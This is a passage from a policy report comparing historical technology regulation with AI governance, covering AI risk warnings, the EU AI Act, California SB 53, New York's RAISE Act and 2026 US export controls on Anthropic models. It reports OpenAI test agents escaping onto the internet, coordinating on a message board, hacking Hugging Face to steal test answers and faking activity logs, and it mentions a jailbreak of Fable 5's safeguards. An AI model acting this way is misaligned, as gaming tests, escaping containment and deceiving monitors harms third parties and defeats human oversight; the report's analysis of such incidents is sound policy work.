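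The researchers also left out alarms that led a company to drop a product without a government order. Their list depends on someone having complained in print. It omits the early rules on recombinant DNA, though the danger was probably close to nonexistent. It also could not include drugs that companies never developed because of the cost of trials. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

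### The cases side by side

The table sets these cases beside fission, recombinant DNA, medicines and aircraft. Where a weak rule came before a strong one, it gives both.

| Case | Warning | First sale or use | Rule | Response lag (years) | Margin (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission: nuclear power | 1938 | 1957 | 1946 | Under 8 | +11 |
| Fission: the bomb | 1938 | 1945 | 1946 | Under 8 | −1 |
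| Recombinant DNA, publicly funded work | 1973 | 1982 | 1976 | 3 | +6 |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | Before September 1937 | 1937 | 1938 | At least 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Thalidomide in the US | 1961 | 1960 (planned) | 1938 | −23 | +22 |
| Civil aircraft | Not dated | 1909 | 1926 | Not dated | −17 |
| CFCs: US ban on sprays | 1974 | 1930s | 1978 | 4 | −40 to −50 |
| CFCs: Montreal Protocol signed | 1974 | 1930s | 1987 | 13 | −50 to −60 |
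| Leaded petrol: first US limits | 1922 | 1923 | 1970s | About 50 | About −50 |
| Leaded petrol: end of US phase-out | 1922 | 1923 | 1996 | 74 | −73 |
| Asbestos: British factory rules | 1898 | 1850s | 1931 | 33 | About −75 |
| Asbestos: European bans | 1898 | 1850s | 1999–2005 | 101–107 | −145 to −150 |

The approval law already in place probably best explains the thalidomide result. Henderson and his allies complained of inadequate evidence in 1925 much as Kelsey did later, and they had better grounds because Ethyl's lead additive had already killed workers. But Ethyl did not need their approval. This does not explain how the United States came to have an approval law, which it passed after the elixir deaths.

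Deaths as sudden and visible as those help to explain why Congress moved within months. Leaded petrol offers an unusually clean comparison, because the same chemical harmed people both quickly and slowly. After it killed factory workers within days, New York banned sales and Ethyl suspended them within months. It poisoned the public slowly, and binding federal limits took half a century. Henderson predicted this in 1925, saying that conditions would worsen so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. The main exception is CFCs, on which the United States acted because of a forecast.

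Cheap substitutes, often given as the reason for the success with CFCs, do seem to have helped, because spray cans could use other propellants and sprays were the first use the United States banned. But leaded petrol had a substitute too. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting on petrol blended with 30% alcohol and praised the fuel. Once General Motors had invested in lead, he and his superior denied that any alternative existed. Alcohol was likely to be much less profitable, and Midgley had put its price at two dollars a gallon. Leaded petrol began to be phased out when carmakers themselves needed unleaded fuel.

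The effect of having few producers is less clear. Regulators can watch a few firms more easily than thousands, as they do with reactors. But the lead additive in petrol had essentially one American supplier, Ethyl, which made resistance easier. Ethyl refused to let dealers who sold alcohol blends handle its additive, and by the mid-1930s at least 70% of American petrol contained it.

Rivalry with another state led governments to act quickly on fission, but they acted by building a bomb. In his 1925 letter, Hayhurst cited competition between nations as a reason not to restrict a product he privately thought dangerous. Rivalry seems to speed up state responses in general, but it seems to do little for regulation and may well slow it.

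The industry paid for nearly all the research on lead for four decades, and its control of the evidence did great damage. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, on the grounds that it was entirely safe. Asbestos manufacturers made sure that early studies of their workers used the words "tumour" or "malignancy" instead of "cancer". Drug companies also ran their own tests, but drugs needed legal approval, so a gap in the evidence kept them off the market, whereas it kept lead on sale. The warning about CFCs came from university scientists who did not work for the manufacturers.

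There are too few cases to tell how much each explanation matters, especially since several tend to occur together. When harm develops slowly, for instance, a company has more time to build its market and dominate the research. The most consistent pattern is that warnings had little effect when the people giving them had to prove harm and the sellers held the data.

### The Internet and encryption

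Sometimes the government does not want to regulate. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes how the US government paid for the early Internet and then deliberately handed it over to private networks. The Department of Defense funded the first research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) ran the main network in the 1980s. The NSF encouraged private networks to grow alongside its own, which it stopped funding in 1995. By then, officials had a 1994 National Research Council report on the likely problems, including pricing, ethics and regulation.

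Vermeer thinks this may be a best case for leadership by private companies and engineers, but the state lost some control. When the government later asked the Internet's main standards body to make lawful interception easier, the engineers refused, saying the change would weaken security and lead to more crime. The absence of a rule can therefore result from a decision or a delay, and the four dates don't show which.

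The United States had controls on encryption early and then lost them. Until the 1970s only governments had much use for secret codes. Then academics funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF) invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to get the NSF to stop funding such work. It also told an engineers' association that a planned conference on cryptography would break arms-export rules. After bad publicity and hearings in Congress, the agency began talks with universities in 1979, and the two sides agreed on a limited review of research.

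For the next two decades, the government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The rule predated most of the commercial market, so on paper the government had acted in time. But banks, hospitals and online shops came to need encryption, and officials stopped consulting the companies that made it. In 1996 the National Research Council concluded that wider use would do more good than harm. Court cases and new legislation followed, and most of the controls were gone within a few years.

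Vermeer judges that the controls probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but determined users, who may have worried the government most, got it anyway. American firms lost sales to foreign competitors. Developers also built deliberately weak export versions of encryption into common standards, and researchers were still finding related security holes in 2023. Vermeer concludes that governments find it much harder to control knowledge and software than physical goods.

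### Technologies that societies held back

Some technologies never reached wide use even though they looked valuable. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects examples, including Japan's 250-year ban on firearms and a proposed bomb hundreds of thousands of times more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima. Of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most ended without a bomb. The reasons were often mundane, such as cost, bureaucratic quarrels or error. Investors in England avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

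*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises three detailed studies by Korzekwa's colleague Jeffrey Heninger on nuclear power, deliberate cooling of the climate, and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. Korzekwa puts the potential value of each in the billions or trillions of dollars, and finds that social disapproval held them back, especially when enforceable rules supported it. Regulators also had reason to be strict, since people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for refusing something good.

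Restraint can sustain itself, because a technology that nobody uses does not get cheaper or safer. Opponents of climate-cooling experiments said that nobody had shown the method to be safe, but blocking the experiments prevented anyone from showing it. Some of this restraint may have been a mistake. Korzekwa thinks American nuclear safety rules are far too strict, and that earlier trials on volunteers might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives.

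Korzekwa mainly doubts whether anyone had a strong incentive to pursue nuclear power, since much of its benefit is cleaner air, which electricity companies can't charge for. By contrast, three large companies collected the profit from leaded petrol while the public bore the harm. This suggests that a society can hold back a technology more easily when its benefits are spread thinly across many people. Korzekwa expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power, which would make restraint harder.

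### What famous cases leave out

All 14 cases in the 2001 volume involved a danger that proved real. This was reasonable for a book about late lessons, but nobody can use those cases to work out how often governments should heed a warning. Suppose that scientists raise 100 alarms, of which ten are right, and the government ignores them all. A historian who studies the ten disasters will find a credible warning before each one and conclude that officials should have listened. Officials at the time could not tell which ten were right, and acting on every alarm would have meant 90 needless restrictions. Acting on all 100 might still have been worthwhile if the disasters were bad enough and the restrictions did little harm, but the historian cannot judge that from the ten disasters alone.

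Hindsight also makes the response lags look longer. Historians remember Deane's few sentences about asbestos because she was right, but they rarely search old inspectors' reports for worries about dusts that turned out to be harmless. An official reading her report in 1898 would have seen one complaint among many.

The record leaves out successes too. Maas points out that people remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they cancelled, which makes restraint look rarer than it was. A company that quietly drops a dangerous idea after an engineer objects may leave no record. Historians also tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

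Comparisons within a single case suffer less from these problems. Leaded petrol is among the recorded cases because it did so much harm, but that does not explain why officials acted on the workers' deaths within months and left the public exposed for fifty years. The same companies exposed both groups to the same chemical, under the same government.

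## When did AI researchers give warnings, and when did laws follow?

Mathematicians warned about thinking machines decades before anyone could build one. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, predicted that such machines would soon outstrip human abilities and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He explained little about how this would happen.

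Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician known for his work on automatic control, published a warning in *Science* in 1960. He argued that a machine pursues the purpose its makers put into it, which may differ from what they really want. If it also works much faster than they do, they may notice the mistake too late to stop it. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, added that a machine better than people at every kind of intellectual work could design even better machines, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

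The first widely signed warning came in January 2015, in an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Thousands of people eventually signed it, including many leading AI researchers. The letter was mild and called for more research on making AI reliable and beneficial. The accompanying list of research problems included how to keep control of very capable systems.

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, the institute published a much more demanding letter. It called on all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading developer paused. The AI companies had customers, investors and rivals, unlike the biologists who paused in 1974.

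In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These companies kept developing AI after their leaders endorsed the warning, whereas the makers of leaded petrol had spent decades denying that it harmed the public.

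### Which warning starts the clock?

The response lag for AI depends almost entirely on which of these statements counts as technical awareness. The table shows the lag from each statement to August 2025, when the European Union's duties for makers of general-purpose models began, and to January 2026, when California's law took effect.

| Warning | Years to the EU duties | Years to California's law |
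|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | About 74 | About 75 |
| Wiener, 1960 | About 65 | About 66 |
| Good, 1965 | About 60 | About 60 |
| Open letter, January 2015 | 10.6 | 11 |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Turing's prediction has too little detail to count as a warning. Wiener's and Good's warnings are harder to dismiss because each described a mechanism that safety researchers still study. But both mechanisms required a machine that nobody knew how to build, so an official who read Good in 1965 would have had nothing to regulate. Szilard's 1933 idea of a nuclear chain reaction similarly depended on a reaction that nobody had yet found.

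The 2023 statements seem too late to mark the start of technical awareness. They showed that many leading researchers and company heads took the danger seriously, but technical awareness requires only a credible account of the danger, and others had given one years before.

That leaves 2015 or soon after as the starting date. By then programs could learn to play video games from the images on the screen, so researchers could study how a real learning system goes wrong. In 2016 a group from Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which explained how such a program might earn a high score in a way its designers never wanted. The response lag from then is about ten years, longer than for recombinant DNA and far shorter than for leaded petrol. The starting date also depends on the danger. The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* described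 the risk of AI-assisted hacking in detail, so the lag for that risk would be about eight years.

Officials had heard the general warning by October 2016, when a White House report discussed superintelligent AI and concluded that these long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy. Most of the later delay was therefore a failure to act, though officials were following the prevailing expert view that machines with general intelligence were decades away.

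None of this affects the margin. ChatGPT became publicly available in November 2022 and California's law took effect in January 2026, so the margin was about −3 years. The law preceded every model released since it took effect. A rule also preceded the Boeing 737 MAX, so for these newer models, what the rule requires matters more than whether it came first.

### The first official responses

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order gave nobody the power to block a release. The department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President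 Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

If the order counts as effective regulation, the United States responded to the pause letter in about seven months, then revoked the order within another fifteen. Measuring the response lag only up to the first rule doesn't show whether that rule lasted.

Two days after Biden signed the order, the British government opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a non-binding declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also used the summit to launch its AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a task force set up earlier that year, and the United States announced its own institute the same week. The American institute is part of the successor to the standards laboratory that Lyman Briggs ran when he chaired the uranium committee in 1939. In 2025 Britain renamed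 its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Staff at both institutes test frontier models, sometimes before release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. This pre-market oversight arrived quickly, but it depended on the companies' consent.

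### Did attention or danger move governments?

The first burst of AI rules came without a disaster, although many people had expected governments to wait for one, as Congress had before the elixir deaths of 1937. According to Fortune (2026), some AI security experts thought policymakers would need a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the American reactor accident of 1979. By one hand-compiled count covering 2015 to 2025, official measures on AI rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT to one a month afterwards. News coverage was unusually favourable at the time, and public searches for AI jumped. Once the analysis allowed for search interest, the volume of news coverage did not help predict new measures. Governments may have been responding more to AI's prominence than to signs of danger.

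This is weak evidence. Statistical tests could not show whether attention leads to rules or whether both were rising together. The count also includes non-binding measures. The pause letter and the extinction statement both appeared within six months of ChatGPT's release, so a jump after November 2022 could be a response to the warnings about as easily as to ChatGPT's popularity.

ChatGPT clearly changed the EU's AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021 with no rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators added a chapter on them after ChatGPT appeared. The Act took more than three years to pass, and the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* warns that it will be hard to amend.

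Governments that already had a usable law moved faster. Italy's privacy regulator used the EU's data protection rules to block ChatGPT about four months after its launch. Like Frances Kelsey, it didn't need a new statute. China built on its earlier rules for algorithms and had binding rules for public chatbots within nine months of ChatGPT's launch. These rules require a security assessment and registration for many services, which makes them closer to an approval regime than anything in Europe or America. But they deal largely with what chatbots may tell the public, and much less with the dangers in the 2023 statements.

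### The American bills lost their strongest parts

California's first attempt was Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, and according to the California State Assembly's analysis, it would have imposed duties before training began. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the bill also required annual outside audits and a kill switch. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Eight California members of Congress called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", OpenAI's leaders opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

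In the same month, Newsom asked three academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which resulted, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would publish how they manage risks and outsiders would check. Bommasani and colleagues also argued that lawmakers should accept predictions and simulations as evidence, not only harms that had already happened.

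Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice. An earlier draft still required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give auditors time to set up, according to the California State Assembly. The final text does not (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic, however, backed the bill, while Assembly records list the Silicon Valley Leadership Group among its opponents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

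New York also weakened its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act after legislators passed it in June 2025. The original version banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after securing a promise of changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended law of March 2026 follows California's closely and drops the ban. It also cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of what they were, so a company now risks $1 million instead of $10 million the first time it breaks the law, and $3 million instead of $30 million after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

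Most of the requirements that survived were already common practice. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks, though not all reported consistently. The new duties therefore placed little extra burden on those developers, much as the recombinant DNA guidelines had placed little on scientists.

Even these laws have met federal resistance. In December 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has nevertheless enacted a frontier AI law too.

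### What developers must do before release

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold. All makers of general-purpose models must keep technical documents and, with some exceptions for open models, share information with firms that build on them. Makers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks it finds, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents.

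These duties began on 2 August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. By the strict definition, California's law therefore became effective regulation seven months before Europe's. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, mainly those on AI in high-risk uses such as hiring, but the proposal did not change these dates. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

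The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents and test a model itself. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. However, nobody has to approve a model before its release, and removing an open-weight model from the market would do little about copies people had already downloaded.

In California, any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a short report on its intended uses and restrictions. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a safety framework, and its report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage,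 in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

The report is due "before, or concurrently with" release, so a company can post it when it releases the model, and no official has to read it first.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its one extra condition is that large developers may not deploy a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence, but the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so the condition registers companies without testing their models.

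| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Trigger for the main duties | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
| Before release | Notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce risks | Publish a framework and a report on the model | Same as California, and register |
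| Power over release | No approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | None | None for a registered company |
| Deadline for reporting the main safety incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European penalty is $300 million. California's maximum penalty for one violation is about an hour of that company's revenue.

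### The first year of SB 53

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board where they left notes for one another, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents pursued a good test result in a way that nobody wanted, a kind of failure Wiener described in 1960.

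According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its part five days later. Neither announcement resulted from SB 53. A state official told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

That reading is open to argument. Most of the law's triggers require death, injury or a catastrophe, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, except during a test designed to provoke deception. The agents had faked parts of their activity logs during a test of hacking, so that exception may not apply. The deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law gives no measure for that.

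Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have advanced state policy by about two years. Both are judging in hindsight, and Wiener is judging his own bill. Its compulsory audits would have begun only in 2026. Still, an auditor appointed under the law could have examined what OpenAI's chosen investigators did not. Those investigators, from the AI research groups METR and Redwood Research, examined only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess the company's safeguards.

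Compliance with the law's routine paperwork is also in doubt. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

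California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the hack in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the attack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

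Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable account in *Trust but Verify*. They see SB 53 as a first step whose main purpose is to gather evidence for later laws, and they want California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Singer was also a lead writer of the 2025 report that recommended this approach, so he is partly assessing his own design. It is fair to judge a disclosure law by the information it gathers, but in its first summer SB 53 did not require a report of the most informative incident.

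These laws mainly require disclosure. Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market until Merrell produced better evidence, but a Californian official who finds a developer's safety tests inadequate cannot delay the model's release. The attorney general can sue for a fine if the company has broken the law or its own framework, but SB 53 provides no penalty for honestly publishing a weak assessment under a weak framework.

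## What happened when the US government stepped in around releases in 2026?

In June 2026 the federal government went beyond anything in the state laws. It used an export law written mainly for goods to make one company withdraw two models. It also got another company to delay a release by making a request that had no legal force.

### The Mythos announcement and the withdrawn draft

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased general-purpose model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated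 tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

Anthropic gave a restricted preview of the model to about a dozen large organisations and more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Partners were to pay once their free credits ran out. When Anthropic announced the model, it was already discussing the model's hacking ability with US officials, so the government knew of the danger by then at the latest. In 1941, by contrast, Mark Oliphant had to fly to Washington to find out what had happened to the warning about the atomic bomb.

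In May the government made new testing agreements with AI companies, and the White House prepared an executive order. The draft was much milder than the "FDA for AI" some officials had talked of. It invited developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 90 days before other partners got them, and it expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

The White House called off the signing ceremony for an executive order on AI after it had already invited technology executives. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had until recently been the White House's AI czar. President Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China. Emery Hayhurst made much the same argument in 1925 against restricting leaded petrol.

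Trump signed an order on 2 June after all. Its text is nearly identical to the draft Politico published on 22 May, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). The main change cut the 90 days to 30. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some in the industry had wanted 14, and the signed version also added the commerce secretary to the officials consulted.

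### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order's review of models, set out in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers only their ability to hack. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days to develop a classified test of that ability and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting White House officials and others. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* contrasts the classified test with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria are public.

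A developer can ask for a decision while it is still working on a model. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, so that the operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days therefore come before the restricted preview, and the public release may be later still. Thirty days is the maximum, so a review could be much shorter. The order does not specify what happens if the examiners find something alarming. An AI developer can also skip the review altogether, whereas the 1938 drug law required a company to wait up to 60 days for the regulator's answer.

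The order says that nothing in "this section" authorises compulsory licensing or clearance before release. But a later section preserves the authority that departments have under existing law, and the Commerce Department already had authority over exports. Within ten days, it used that authority to restrict a model without breaching the wording of the order.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models by it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. It proposes adding assessors from research centres that work for the government under contract and take no money from AI developers. It also calls for published criteria for trusted partners, since there are none. Publishing criteria would cost little, and firms will want to know why a competitor got early access to such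 a model, because that access is valuable.

### Three days on the market

On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic extended Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The expansion damaged Anthropic's relations with the security agencies. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some reports named as the firm, denied any link to China. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next release.

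That release came on 9 June, when Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few selected partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. As a safety margin, Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too.

The government had a chance to object before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had given officials the launch date several times and heard no objection.

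Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon reported it to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

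Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. By the company's account, they called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including those on Anthropic's staff, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

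On 26 June Lutnick let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

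### How export law could switch off a model

American export rules cover technical information as well as goods. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the rules treat this as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

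The letter to Anthropic combined these powers. It treated the models as controlled technology and their use over the internet as a release of that technology. On this reading, Anthropic exported controlled technology whenever a model answered a foreigner's question, and it needed a licence to do so.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second provision seems a weak basis for a rule that also covered Canadians and Britons.

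The claim that using a model counts as an export is even more doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users see only the model's answers, not its weights or code. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

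The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The regulations are a poor precedent for this argument because they do not count giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct some of the source code from it.

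An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter stood "on very shaky legal ground".

The letter went out quickly because so few people had to approve it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed it and that none needed to (S&P Global, 2026). By contrast, the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications.

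The letter also worked because Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers. It would have had as little effect on an open-weight model as the old export controls had on determined users of encryption.

### Security, misunderstanding or politics?

Officials said the danger was serious. Sacks, who was still advising the administration, wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company was overconfident and had dismissed the finding as isolated. Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks. He said CAISI was responsible for such assessments.

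Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and it later published its own tests in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write that code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weakest.

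Anthropic was defending its own product, so these results need outside support, and they have a little. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. She thought the researchers had asked questions that a system's defenders would normally ask. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

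Others suspected the administration wanted to punish Anthropic, which had refused to sign a Pentagon contract unless it ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a designation the company is challenging in court. After the June letter the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that events kept proving the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, also quotes a security researcher who thought Anthropic had brought this on itself by advertising its model as a kind of munition.

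A problem with the political explanation is that two weeks later the government also restrained OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with it. This was consistent with an administration official's statement on 13 June that any model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the government. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline after its own. Sacks also changed his position quickly. In May he reportedly dismissed a voluntary review as something only "doomers" wanted, and in June he defended a compulsory withdrawal.

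The jailbreak alone probably does not explain the order. The NSA had wanted controls before Fable was released, and models that the government left alone could also find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Officials seem to have worried about the whole class of models and trusted Anthropic less after the dispute over its partners. The jailbreak gave them a reason to act that day. It is not known how much the Pentagon quarrel contributed.

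### The delay to GPT-5.6

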